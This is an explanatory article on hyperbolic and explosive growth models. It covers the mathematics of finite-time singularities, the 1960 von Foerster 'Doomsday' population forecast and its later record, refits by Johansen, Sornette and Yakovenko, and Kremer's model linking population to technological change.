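# Hyperbolic and explosive growth models as long-range technology forecasts

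## How hyperbolic growth works and why it reaches infinity

In hyperbolic growth, a quantity's percentage growth rate rises as the quantity gets larger. A bank deposit at fixed interest grows exponentially instead. It gains the same percentage every year, so each doubling takes equally long. With hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the equation that describes the quantity reaches infinity at a definite date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity.

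In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a formula in which world population becomes infinite in November 2026. Since then researchers have fitted accelerating curves to population, economic output, computing power and the abilities of AI systems. Some of them treat the singularity, the date when the curve becomes infinite, as a forecast, usually of an upheaval in human affairs and rarely of a literal infinity. Others ask whether the feedback behind these curves could produce explosive growth, meaning that world output grows by 30% a year or more, about ten times the recent rate. Most of this work uses one short equation.

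### The equation and its solution

Let y be the quantity and t the time in years. The equation is

dy/dt = s · y^(1+B)

The left side is the amount y gains per year. Dividing both sides by y gives the percentage growth rate, s · y^B. The scale exponent B therefore sets how strongly size affects the growth rate. With B = 0, the growth rate is the constant s, and growth is exponential. With B = 1, doubling y doubles the growth rate. With B = 0.5, y has to quadruple for the growth rate to double.

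The MAA, the Mathematical Association of America, solves the equation on a teaching page by separating the variables: collect everything containing y on one side and time on the other, then integrate. With y₀ as the starting value, the result is

1/y^B = 1/y₀^B − s · B · t

For any B above 0, the right side is a straight line that drops by the same amount every year. Such a line must hit zero, and when 1/y^B is zero, y is infinite. Now write g for the growth rate at the start, which equals s · y₀^B. Rearranging gives

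y(t) = y₀ / (1 − g·B·t)^(1/B)

with the singularity at t = 1/(g·B). Only today's growth rate and the exponent enter the date.

The growth rate here is the rate at one instant. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with B = 0.39, in which software initially improves at a rate equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months. By the formula, the singularity is 16.65 months away. Because growth speeds up during the first doubling, that doubling takes only 3.94 months. If the first doubling instead takes 4.5 months, the singularity is 19 months away. A forecaster given "a doubling time of 4.5 months" therefore needs to know whether it describes the initial rate or the length of the first doubling.

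Infinitely many doublings can fit into a finite time because each takes a fixed fraction of the time the previous one took. If a quantity starts at 1 and initially grows at 2% a year, with B = 1, its first doubling takes 25 years, the next 12.5, and the next 6.25. Each takes half as long as the one before, so the time remaining after a doubling equals the length of that doubling, and the total approaches 50 years without exceeding it. For other values of B, each doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the previous one. At B = 0.5, that is about 71%, and the doublings add up to 100 years.

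Sornette and Cauwels (2014), in *Financial bubbles*, present a coarser version of the same sum and connect it with Zeno's paradox of the arrow that must keep covering half the remaining distance. Their population also begins at 2% growth, but its growth rate jumps only when a doubling is complete. The first doubling takes 34.65 years, the second takes 17.33, and the series adds up to 69.3 years. The smooth curve reaches infinity in 50 years because its growth rate rises continuously.

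### Three curves that start alike

The table follows three quantities that all start at 1 with 2% growth and differ only in B.

| Year | B = 1 | B = 0.5 | B = 0 (exponential) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25 | 2.00 | 1.78 | 1.65 |
| 45 | 10 | 3.3 | 2.5 |
| 49 | 50 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| 50 | infinite | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| 99 | – | 10,000 | 7.2 |
| 100 | – | infinite | 7.4 |

After 25 years, the neighbouring curves differ by roughly 10%, which would be an ordinary error in most long historical series. Yet one curve becomes infinite 25 years later, another 75 years later, and the third never does. The curves are easy to tell apart by year 45, but by then 90% of the time to the earliest singularity has passed. The growth rates separate sooner than the levels (in year 25 they are 4%, 2.7% and 2%), but this helps less than it might, because a growth rate is a difference between two noisy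 levels and is noisier than either.

Li and colleagues calculate how many improvements an observer in an unrealistically good position would need to see to tell acceleration from steady growth. This observer sees every improvement arrive, knows the starting pace, and knows exactly how steep any acceleration would be. If each improvement adds 10% and B is 0.39, their formula gives roughly 30 improvements for a 5% chance of error either way. By then the quantity has grown about seventeenfold, and about two thirds of the expected time to the singularity has passed. Real observers would do worse because they have to estimate all of these things from the same data.

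Plotting 1/y instead of y turns a hyperbola with B = 1 into a straight line, because 1/y^B falls at a constant rate. In the example, 1/y falls from 1 at the start to 0.5 after 25 years, 0.1 after 45 and 0 after 50. An exponential plotted the same way flattens out and never reaches zero. Yakovenko (2025) plotted world population this way in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*. From about 1800 to 2000, the points lie close to a straight line that would reach zero in 2030. After 2000, they rise above it.

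This graph lets readers see the singularity date directly, where the line meets the axis. Earlier researchers had mostly plotted the logarithm of population against the logarithm of the time left, which requires choosing the date first. Johansen and Sornette, in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, tried 2030, 2040 and 2050. Yakovenko reports that these dates gave fitted powers of 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14, which correspond to scale exponents of about 1.14, 0.99 and 0.88. A later date goes with a weaker feedback, and it is hard to tell from scattered data which pair is right. The inverse graph largely hides this trade-off instead of removing it, because its line is straight only if B is 1. It also compresses all values of y from 10 to infinity into the strip between 0.1 and 0, where a tiny bend in the line changes y enormously.

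### Ever faster, but never infinite

Growth reaches a singularity only if its doubling times shrink fast enough. If successive doublings take 1 year, then 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their total time still grows past any limit, although slowly, so the quantity stays finite on every date.

Growth of roughly this kind is a double exponential, an exponential whose exponent itself grows exponentially. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* gives a version in which the growth rate is proportional to 1 + ln y, where ln is the natural logarithm. With a starting value of 1 and initial growth of 2% a year, y reaches 1.91 after 25 years, 4.3 after 45, about 600 after 100 and about 10^23 after 200. It never becomes infinite, but in year 25 its value is between those of the hyperbola that reaches infinity in year 50 and the one that reaches infinity in year 100.

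Sandberg also squares the logarithm, making the growth rate proportional to 1 + (ln y)². This curve reaches a singularity 78.5 years from the same start, but it is only at 1.73 after 25 years and 3.5 after 45, below the double exponential on both dates. So the curve that is ahead for decades may be the one that stays finite. The early part of a curve can't show whether growth will reach a singularity, because that depends on how the feedback behaves at sizes nobody has observed.

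Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, makes a case for logarithmic feedback over a power law. If each AI researcher's contribution rises with the logarithm of the number of other researchers, because colleagues' findings help a little, the number of AI researchers grows as a double exponential, which has no singularity. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, likewise finds a singularity when the AI's growth equation has a power above 1, and none when the feedback is logarithmic. The power law is popular largely because it is convenient, but it cannot represent growth that is faster than exponential and still has no singularity, because any B above 0, however small, produces a singularity at a finite date. Ord also points out that a growth rate that keeps rising in equal steps, such as 10% a month,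 then 20%, then 30%, never produces a singularity, though a forecaster might take it as a sign of one.

A logistic curve bends the other way. Its equation is

dy/dt = a · y · (1 − y/K)

where K is a ceiling. While y is small the bracket is close to 1 and growth looks exponential; as y nears K the bracket shrinks to zero and growth stops. Sornette and Cauwels give the example of sheep brought to Tasmania around 1800, which multiplied freely until food ran short. With a ceiling of 10 and 2% initial growth, the curve stands at 1.62 after 25 years, against 1.65 for the pure exponential.

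Logistic and hyperbolic growth are closely related. Multiplied out, the logistic equation has a term in y and a negative term in y². Yakovenko makes the negative term positive, which produces a curve that starts out exponential and ends in a singularity. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) derives the same equation using an approximation that holds only while the feedback is weak, and warns that the approximation fails near the singularity. Without the approximation, the feedback is stronger and the curve reaches infinity sooner. Still, an equation that fits well at modest sizes may reach infinity only because it is extended to sizes at which it no longer holds. A hyperbola can be the early part of an S-shaped curve, just as an exponential can.

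### Growth in steps

All the singularities described so far depend on continuous time in which every gain immediately starts contributing to further growth. Real feedback has delays, because people must grow up before they can have children, and a new machine must be built before anyone can use it to design the next one.

If the B = 1 example grows in yearly steps, with 0.02 × y² added to y at the end of each year, it never reaches infinity, because a finite number of finite additions gives a finite total. In year 50, when the smooth curve becomes infinite, y is 18. It is about 575 in year 55 and more than 10^36 in year 60. In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025) point out that the stepwise versions of models of population and innovation likewise continue past the date at which the smooth versions end.

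Ord shows that a stepwise process has a singularity if and only if infinitely many steps fit into a finite time and the quantity grows without bound over those steps. If the steps take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, their total duration is infinite, so no amount of growth per step is enough. If the durations shrink slightly faster, so that their total is finite, even small and shrinking additions are enough, provided they add up to infinity. Li and colleagues similarly find that adding a fixed delay to smooth growth, however short the delay, turns the singularity into a double exponential.

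Since no factory or training run can take zero time, Ord regards growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite as the normal case. This is a good argument against growth reaching infinity, but a much weaker one against an upheaval. Roodman (2020) observes in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* that "chunky steps" still lead to very big numbers. In the yearly example, they do so within a decade of the date the smooth equation gives.

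### Mathematical and technological singularities

The word "singularity" entered discussions of technology as a metaphor. In a 1958 tribute to the mathematician John von Neumann, Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about how accelerating progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and would leave human intelligence far behind. The writer Vernor Vinge gave the idea its present name in a 1993 essay, and stressed that people cannot foresee what would happen after such a point.

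None of the three needed a curve that goes to infinity. Sandberg collects nine meanings of "technological singularity", among them accelerating change, the arrival of superhuman intelligence and a horizon past which prediction fails. Only one of the nine is infinite progress in finite time, and he finds few if any people who think it plausible. He complains that critics have dismissed the whole subject as unphysical because all these meanings share one term. Kendiukhov separates a "weak" singularity, at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence, from a "strong" one, at which it becomes infinite. Exponential or even linear growth is enough for the weak kind.

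Forecasts from hyperbolic curves often fail to separate three claims: that growth accelerated in the past, that it will keep accelerating, and that something happens at the singularity date. Historical data can test the first claim, and a person can accept it without accepting the other two. The second claim needs its own support because acceleration can end. By Roodman's figures, the population growth rate rose for a very long time, peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, and had fallen by half by 2020.

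The claim about the date is the hardest to defend. Johansen and Sornette interpret their singularity, in 2052 give or take ten years, as a sign of an abrupt change of regime, and they count the slowing of population growth since 1970 as its start. But if a slowdown 80 years early confirms the date, it is hard to see what would count against it. Bellina and colleagues object that the equations include no shortage of land, energy or anything else that would stop growth, so the date has practically nothing to do with when growth will stop. Interpreting a singularity as a change of regime has a better record in finance. Sornette and Cauwels recount a warning published in June 2005 that the US housing market would change radically by mid-2006, and prices peaked in early 2006. But there are many market bubbles on which to test the method and only one world history.

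If a quantity must stay finite, its growth has to leave the hyperbolic curve before the singularity date, by slowing down, collapsing or switching to another fast but finite path. Some quantities can become infinite, however. Ord's example is the average time a machine runs between failures, which becomes infinite when the machine stops making mistakes, even though its success rate has only risen to 100%.

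## The 1960 forecast of infinite population in November 2026

In *Doomsday* (1960), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population and found that the curve reached infinity late in 2026. All three worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois. Heinz von Foerster, a physicist, was a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. The paper treats humanity as a self-regulating system.

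### People as a coalition against nature

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" begins with a population that has unlimited food and no predators. The population's growth rate, called productivity in the paper, is the birth rate minus the death rate. If productivity is constant, growth is exponential. Biologists usually assume that crowding lowers productivity, because animals compete for food and become easier prey. This assumption leads to the logistic curve, which fits fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes reasonably well.

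Von Foerster and his co-authors thought humans were different because they can communicate. They put the point in terms of game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice. Animals that communicate poorly play a game with many players, in which one animal's gain is nearly always another's loss. People can form coalitions, until the whole species plays as a single player against nature. A larger coalition should be a more capable one, so productivity should rise with numbers. As evidence the authors offer one sentence on social organisation, the growth of cities and mass communication. They then assume that productivity a rises as a power of the population N:

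a = a₀ · N^(1/k)

This is the equation of hyperbolic growth with a scale exponent of 1/k. Its solution is

N = K / τ^k

where τ is the number of years left until the singularity, which the authors call "doomsday", and K is a constant.

The coalition argument gives a reason to expect a larger population to grow faster, but not to expect a power law, which the authors call tentative, or the singularity that follows from it. The argument also assumes that the gains from cooperation will increase the population.

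### Fitting the date

The authors found 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, after throwing out those that seemed to copy one another. They fitted the curve by least squares, which chooses the values that make the squared errors as small as possible. The date came out at 2026.87, give or take 5.50 years, K at 1.79 × 10^11, and k at 0.990 ± 0.009. The typical error was about 7%. With k so close to 1, the scale exponent is almost exactly 1 too, so each doubling uses up half the time left. (The paper prints 0.445 of the time left, but its own equation gives 0.50.)

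Von Foerster and colleagues reassured readers that they were extrapolating only 4% beyond their last observation, since 69 years is a small addition to nearly 2,000. But the extrapolation is enormous when measured in people, because the formula has population doubling fewer than five times between the year 0 and 1958, then infinitely many times in the remaining years.

The margins of error are also too narrow, because they reflect only the scatter of the chosen estimates around the curve. The formula gives about 95 million people for the year 0, but Johansen and Sornette cite an estimate of about 300 million for the same period. A curve fitted to that figure would have a different exponent and date.

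The decimal .87 corresponds to Friday, 13 November 2026, von Foerster's birthday. With a margin of five and a half years either way, the day has no statistical meaning, and Yakovenko calls it a joke. It is less clear how much of the rest was meant as a joke. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, MacEachern, a historian who went through von Foerster's papers, notes that he had trained as a magician and never broke character in public. A draft had humanity "choke" to death, which became "our great-great-grandchildren" being "squeezed to death" in the published version. Under the formula, such crowding would come only at the very end. Each person would still have about 760 square metres of land one year before the singularity, and would be down to one square metre only about 11 hours before it.

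A line under the title makes the forecast conditional on population growing as it had for two millennia. But the text also expresses "considerable confidence" that technology will keep pace for at least three more generations, and claims to predict doomsday to within about ten years. The serious argument seems to be that hunger would not stop population growth, so people would have to stop it themselves. The paper proposed a "peoplo-stat", a thermostat for population, which would halve the birth rate and bring the average family down to slightly more than two children.

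### Charlemagne's forecast and the first human

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" defends its extrapolation by imagining earlier rulers making it. According to the paper, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110, and Napoleon to within 30, if each had had the formula and the evidence available at the time. Because the errors shrink steadily, the method appears to be converging on a real event.

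The error in the forecast date shrinks over the centuries mostly because less time is left. When the scale exponent is close to 1, the time left is roughly one divided by the growth rate, so an error of a quarter in the growth rate produces an error of about a quarter in the time left, whatever the century. Charlemagne's 300-year error in 800 is 24% of the roughly 1,227 years left. Elizabeth's error in 1600 is 26% of the time left, Napoleon's in 1810 is 14%, and the 1960 paper's own ten-year error is 15%. Measured this way, the forecast barely changed between Charlemagne and Elizabeth, or between Napoleon and 1960. The comparison also assumes that the rulers already had the equation, although the main doubt was whether the equation would continue to hold.

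The convergence did not continue either. In 1970 population was growing at about 2.1% a year, so the same rule would have put the singularity in about 2018. By 2020 growth had fallen below 1%, which moved the date past 2120.

The authors also ran the formula backwards for fun. It gives about 200,000 people a million years ago, which is not absurd. But it puts the first human, when N equals 1, about 200 billion years ago, roughly eight times the 24 billion years they cite as the age of the universe. They explained this by saying that communication loses its meaning when there is hardly anyone to talk to. In the equation, the growth rate shrinks along with the population, so going from one person to two takes more than 100 billion years.

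Yakovenko removes this absurdity by adding a constant to the growth rate, so that even a tiny population grows at a steady pace, tripling about every three thousand years. But his curve for the period before 1700 then reaches one person about 54,000 years ago, far too late for the first human. Both equations can come close to the recorded figures of the last two thousand years, yet their dates for the first human differ by a factor of several million. Von Foerster and his coauthors correctly blamed their equation's failure in the distant past on their assumption about communication. They did not similarly question the assumption behind their forecast, that people turn prosperity into children, though it was just as untested.

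### The critics and the early scorecard

In March 1961, *Science* printed letters, including Robertson, Bond and colleagues' *Doomsday* (1961), and a reply from the authors. An exchange with the demographer Ansley Coale followed in June. According to UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity’s collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026), some researchers called the conclusions nonsensical and absurd. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that critics also objected that the model neglected practical limits on how fast people can reproduce.

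In late 2016, ten years before the forecast date, the formula requires the population to grow by 10% a year. If a quarter of the population are women of childbearing age, two in five of them would have to give birth every year, even if nobody died. Two years before the date, each would need to have two children a year. Biology alone therefore rules out the last decade of the curve, so the population could not become infinite. But it does not rule out 18 billion people, the number the formula gives for late 2016, so the biological objection does not show that the warning was wrong.

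According to MacEachern, von Foerster wrote the replies alone, though all three authors signed them. He wrote a withering answer to one letter, learned at the last moment that the letter was a joke, and had to rewrite it before publication. In 1962 the authors published a further reply, "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies", which Umpleby lists with the rest of the exchange in *Papers on World Population*. The two sides disagreed about method. Demographers built their projections from birth and death rates, while von Foerster's side thought the long record of total population already reflected what mattered, including people's ability to increase their own resources.

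The formula predicted world population well for about thirty years. In 1975 the mathematician James Serrin asked in *Science* whether doomsday was on target, and in 1987 Stuart Umpleby published a note there titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The table compares the formula's values with actual population, using Johansen and Sornette's dates for each additional billion and Yakovenko's figure for 2023.

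| Year | Years left | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth rate in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 66.9 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1974 | 52.9 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 1.9% |
| 1987 | 39.9 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 2.5% |
| 2000 | 26.9 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.7% |
| 2023 | 3.9 | 47 | 8.1 | 26% |

In 1987 the world had about 7% more people than the formula predicted, so Umpleby's title was accurate. According to UA.News, MacEachern judged that the formula was more accurate than most demographers' forecasts in the 1970s and 1980s.

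The formula matched growth rates less well. Between 1960 and 1974 population grew by about 2.1% a year, faster than the formula's average of 1.7%. Between 1974 and 1987 it grew by 1.7% a year, when the formula required 2.2%. Growth was therefore already too slow for the formula when Umpleby wrote, and population was still ahead of the forecast only because of the lead it had built up in the 1960s. Judged by population size alone, the forecast would have looked successful for at least ten years after the mechanism behind it had stopped working.

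Actual population stayed ahead of the forecast until the early 1990s. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, still found it ahead in 1994, halfway to the date, while IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026) gives 1993 as the year it fell behind. Rounding the exponent is enough to explain the difference. For 1994, the formula gives 5.6 billion with an exponent of 0.990 and 5.4 billion with an exponent of 1, and the actual population was about 5.6 billion. The gap then widened quickly, with the formula passing 26 billion in 2020.

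The world had about 8.3 billion people on November 13, 2026, according to Pulse Nigeria's *Scientists predicted the world would end today, November 13, 2026* (2026). Researchers marked the date with a "Doomsday Conference" in Vienna, which Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they’re wrong* (2026) describes.

### Falling fertility

The population growth rate peaked within about a decade of the paper. IBTimes UK gives a peak of 2.3% in 1963, while Johansen and Sornette give 2.1% in 1970. According to HuffPost Greece's *Θα έρθει το τέλος του κόσμου στις 13 Νοεμβρίου 2026;* (2026), deaths fell first, so the population grew rapidly, and families around the world began to have fewer children only later.

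This sequence is another possible explanation for the steepest part of the curve. Growth speeds up when deaths fall before births do, then slows when births fall too and the gap between them narrows. In 1960 the gap was still widening "every minute", as von Foerster and colleagues wrote, and an observer who had only the total population could not have distinguished a temporary gap from a feedback that would keep strengthening. The demographers used separate figures for births and deaths, which allowed them to see the question but not to answer it. The demographer Peter McDonald, quoted by IBTimes UK, says fertility is hard to predict more than about ten years ahead, and the 1960 forecast extended 66 years ahead.

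The world's birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, almost exactly the cut the authors asked for, though it fell without a worldwide peoplo-stat. Pulse Nigeria credits contraception, health care, education and women's wider choice of work. In November 1960 a woman in Nova Scotia, pregnant again in middle age, wrote to von Foerster that overpopulation would soon be under control if women could decide how many children to have. Her letter is one of the few from the public in his files. He replied that he agreed wholeheartedly. MacEachern suggests that he may really have been betting on women making this choice, and that events proved him right.

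The population is still growing even though the birth rate has halved, partly because people live longer. In the paper's equations, the birth rate that keeps the population constant is one divided by the average lifespan, so it falls as lifespans increase.

The forecast could have failed because people heeded it, but a simpler explanation is that the paper left out the effect of living standards on family size. Speakers in Vienna cited acid rain and the ozone layer, where alarming predictions led governments to act. But population growth peaked only three to ten years after the paper, which is very little time for an article in *Science* to change the size of families on every continent. More people may well have produced more technology and higher living standards, as the coalition argument holds, but from the 1960s on, better-off people had fewer children. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, describes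 a feedback loop in which people advanced technology and technology increased the population, and calls the end of that second effect the cancellation of the singularity. If so, the failure of the population forecast leaves open whether technology would accelerate again if something other than people closed the loop.

### A later date from more data

Johansen and Sornette repeated the exercise with UN figures up to 1998 and reached their date of 2052, give or take ten years. That range does not overlap with the one from 1960, which ran from mid-2021 to mid-2032.

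Their margin of ten years is also too narrow. When they fitted both the date and the exponent freely, they got 2078 and a power of 1.9. They then added a wave whose cycles get shorter as the singularity approaches, because earlier studies of stock market crashes had found such waves. The best fit with the wave gave 2056, and the second best 2079. To test how stable the result was, they refitted the same formula eight times, each time removing a few points from one end of the data or adding one. Seven of the results fell within 2052 ± 10. The eighth, from data ending in 1970, did not, and they left it out. The margin therefore reflects the effect of changing a few data points but not the choice of formula, which by their own results can move the date by more than twenty years.

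The underlying problem is that a later date can be offset by a larger exponent. In Johansen and Sornette's fits with assumed dates, moving the date from 2030 to 2050 raised the exponent from 0.88 to 1.14. Their free fit continues this pattern, with an exponent of 1.9 for 2078. They admit that many such pairs fit almost equally well, with errors that differ by a few percent at most, which they consider insignificant in data this noisy. Later dates fit the recent centuries better and the earlier centuries worse, so the estimated date depends partly on how much weight an analyst gives to guesses about population in the Middle Ages.

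They found support in the stock market, where the same kind of curve, fitted to the Dow Jones index since 1790, gave 2053. The agreement is less impressive than it seems, because they had rejected most of the Dow fits for having parameters outside ranges they had set in advance, largely from their work on crashes. Simpler curves also gave later dates, 2068 for the Dow and 2067 for the S&P index.

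### A peak instead of infinity

Using data up to 2023, which show growth falling below the hyperbola, Yakovenko concludes that the fast hyperbola describes only the period from about 1700 to 2000, not all of history as von Foerster assumed. Population grew roughly exponentially from 10,000 to 3000 BCE, then somewhat faster than exponentially until about 1693. The number of people added each year then roughly quadrupled, and population began to follow a hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2030.

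He attributes the change to fossil fuels. Between 1700 and 2000, atmospheric carbon dioxide rose almost linearly with population, by about 18 parts per million for each additional billion people. Energy from fuel supported a larger population, which dug up more fuel. This feedback is plausible, but any two quantities that accelerate over the same three centuries would track each other fairly well whatever the cause. Von Foerster had derived nearly the same equation from communication. The shape of the curve can't be used to distinguish between the two explanations, but they imply different endings because coal and oil, unlike communication, can run out.

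To keep the population finite, Yakovenko replaces the hyperbola near its singularity with

N = C / √((2030 − t)² + 32²)

where t is the year and C is 263 billion person-years. Far from 2030 the 32 hardly matters and the curve is the old hyperbola. Close to 2030 it stops the denominator from reaching zero, and the population peaks at 8.23 billion. The curve then falls as it rose, reaching 5.82 billion in 2062, its level in 1998. Yakovenko notes that 64 years, twice the 32 in the formula, is about a human lifespan, and suggests that population growth cannot change its pace much faster than people replace one another.

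The fit to past data is good, but the fall after 2030 comes entirely from the formula, which is symmetrical. An earlier researcher, Sergei Kapitza, kept the same hyperbola finite by letting the yearly increase peak at the singularity date, and his population levels off without falling. Yakovenko rejects this version because the yearly increase peaked decades before 2030. The 2030 date also depends on his choice of formula. He rules out 2040 and 2050 because his peaked curve can't match the figures since 2000 with those dates, but a curve that bends differently might.

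The forecast already looks too low. Yakovenko's formula gives just under 8.2 billion for 2026, and the current estimate of 8.3 billion is above the highest value the curve ever reaches. The gap is only about 1%, and some of it may come from the data, because Yakovenko used World Bank figures, which run slightly below the UN's. A larger problem is that his curve adds fewer than 100 million people between 2026 and 2030, while the UN expects growth to continue for decades. The UN projects a peak near 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, by which time Yakovenko's curve has fallen to a little over 4 billion.

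Yakovenko points out that the UN's projected date for the peak has been moving closer, and that his own early peak roughly agrees with the UN's 2022 low scenario. He adds that a delay of a decade or two would be tiny on the scale of human history. It would, but the UN's main projection puts the peak more than fifty years after his, and a forecast for 2030 has to be judged on the scale of years.

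## Kremer's million years of population and the quality of ancient data

Von Foerster and his co-authors assumed that larger populations grow faster because people cooperate. Economists later gave a more specific reason, based on the fact that ideas are nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea doesn't stop others from using it. Any number of farmers can use the same plough design, for example, and inventing it takes the same effort whether a thousand people or a billion will use it. A larger population therefore produces more inventions, and everyone can use all of them.

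Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, combined this with Thomas Malthus's theory that population grows until it uses up any gain in the food supply. Under that theory, better technology leads to more people instead of richer people. A larger population then has more ideas, which improve technology further.

### From ideas to a hyperbola

In Kremer's simplest model, output Y depends on technology A, population p and a fixed amount of land:

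Y = A · p^α

The power α is below 1, because extra workers on the same land add less and less. Income per person is therefore A · p^(α−1). Malthus's assumption is that population adjusts until this income returns to a fixed level m, which gives

p = (A/m)^(1/(1−α))

If α is 2/3, population rises with the cube of technology, so doubling A feeds eight times as many people. Kremer then assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are:

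growth rate of A = g · p

where g is research output per person. Since each 1% gain in technology raises population by 1/(1−α) percent, or 3% in this example,

growth rate of p = g · p / (1−α)

This is hyperbolic growth with B = 1, the equation von Foerster had fitted without an economic theory.

The exponent B depends on how hard it is to improve technology that is already advanced. The equations above assume that a given number of inventors raises A by the same percentage at any level of technology. If they raise it by a fixed amount instead, B falls to 2/3, which still produces a singularity. If each doubling of technology makes the next percentage gain eight times harder, the eightfold increase in population that the doubling supports is just enough to keep the growth rate constant, so B is 0 and growth is exponential. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*,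 a long critique of Kremer's work, found that the model may stop predicting hyperbolic growth when one of its key parameters is estimated from recent data.

### Fitting a million years

Kremer tested the prediction on 38 estimates of world population, from 125,000 people in 1,000,000 BC to 5.3 billion in 1990. The earliest come from the ecologist Edward Deevey, those from 10,000 BC to 1900 from McEvedy and Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978), and most later ones from the United Nations. Kremer calculated the average growth rate between each date and the next, then regressed it on the population at the start of that period.

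Each additional billion people was associated with about 0.52 percentage points more annual population growth. The fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as the model requires, and accounted for 92% of the variation in growth rates. Starting from the 1990 population, this coefficient implies a singularity in about 2026, the same year von Foerster gave. But it also implies growth of 2.3% a year at the start of the 1980s, when the actual rate was 1.8%. Kremer did not treat the singularity as a forecast.

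When Kremer estimated the exponent from the data, he got values from 0.91 to 1.43, depending on how he weighted the periods and whether he included the years after 1970. With population growing at 2% a year in 1960, the lowest value implies a singularity in 2015 and the highest implies one in 1995. He warned that many values fit almost equally well.

The 92% is weak evidence about ancient history, because all the large growth rates in the table are recent. Garfinkel points out that a population with no growth before 1700 and steady 2% growth afterwards would also show a significant positive exponent, even though its growth rate rose once rather than continuously.

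Roodman, replying to Garfinkel, objected that this leaves out the errors. Any curve fits any data, even the Manhattan skyline, if the gaps between them count as noise. A forecaster has to specify how the noise should behave, and a wrong curve usually produces long runs of errors in the same direction. Kremer had at least checked his errors, with only partly reassuring results. A standard measure of whether successive errors are related, which is 2 when they are unrelated, was 1.10 in his main regression. He suspected a break around 200 BC, and he could also find one in 1800, at the Industrial Revolution, if he ended the data in 1960.

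### Regions cut off by the sea

Kremer's other test hardly depends on ancient population figures. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded land bridges and nearly ended contact between five inhabited regions. If the regions started with similar technology and population densities, the largest had the most inventors and should have advanced fastest.

By 1500 the regions' levels of technology ranked in order of size, as the model predicts. The Old World was the most advanced, followed by the Americas, which had cities and calendars, and then Australia, whose people were hunter-gatherers. Tasmania, slightly smaller than Ireland, lacked boomerangs, spear-throwers and fire-making, and its people had lost the ability to make bone tools. On Flinders Island, which covers about 680 square kilometres, the last inhabitants died out about four thousand years after the sea cut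 them off. If technology were unrelated to size, the chance of five regions falling into this order would be 1 in 120.

The table compares population density in 1500 with the model's values, which Kremer calculated by choosing g to match the Old World.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km², estimated | People per km², model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (matched) |
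| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The model correctly predicts that density barely rose in Australia and Tasmania, but its figure for the Americas is less than a sixth of the estimate. Matching the Old World also requires a feedback more than six times as strong as in the world regression. With a feedback that strong, the Old World's population would have been growing by about 1.4% a year in 1500 and would have become infinite in the 1570s. Kremer suggests that differences in land quality and errors in the starting population may explain part of the mismatch.

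The comparison supports the claim that larger isolated populations invent more, but it covers only five regions, which also differed in climate, crops and animals. It is much weaker evidence about the shape of the world curve, and it does not require B to be 1.

### Where the ancient figures come from

Garfinkel traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC back through the *Atlas*. As far as he could tell, they all derive from "a single speculative paragraph" in a book published decades earlier. From 4000 to 1000 BC the figures are 7, 14, 27 and 50 million, roughly doubling every thousand years, which suggests that someone chose them to fill a gap.

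The sources for other periods are often no better. Newberry (2023), in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history*, reviewed six long population series and found that all consist of educated guesses. McEvedy and Jones based their figures for the time before 10,000 BC partly on how densely gorillas live today. The demographer John Durand graded the estimates in Colin Clark's series from A to D and gave most a D, meaning that they rested on an assumed rate of population growth, which makes it circular to measure growth with them.

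Comparing several series helps less than it might, because the compilers borrowed from one another. Newberry rates HYDE, a widely used historical database, as the best of the six, but finds its figures for years before the mid-twentieth century essentially identical to those in the *Atlas*. The *Atlas* relies on estimates from the 1940s.

Kremer knew the data were poor, but argued that random errors would bias the results against his prediction. If an estimate for one date is too low, growth from that date to the next looks too fast, so low populations appear to grow quickly, the opposite of what he predicted. Filling gaps in the data by assuming steady exponential growth would also hide any acceleration. He noted that McEvedy and Jones pictured history as bursts of growth after great inventions followed by plateaus, so they were unlikely to have adjusted their figures to fit a hyperbola.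 These are good replies to the charge that guesswork created the pattern, but the measurements are still missing.

Kremer also repeated the regression with the series by Deevey, Clark and Durand, and each time the growth rate rose with population. But the series agree mainly about recent centuries. For 4000 BC, Deevey's estimate is 86.5 million people, while the *Atlas* gives 7 million. In Deevey's series, the growth rate falls from 0.07% a year before 4000 BC to 0.01% over the next four thousand years, whereas a hyperbolic model requires it to rise.

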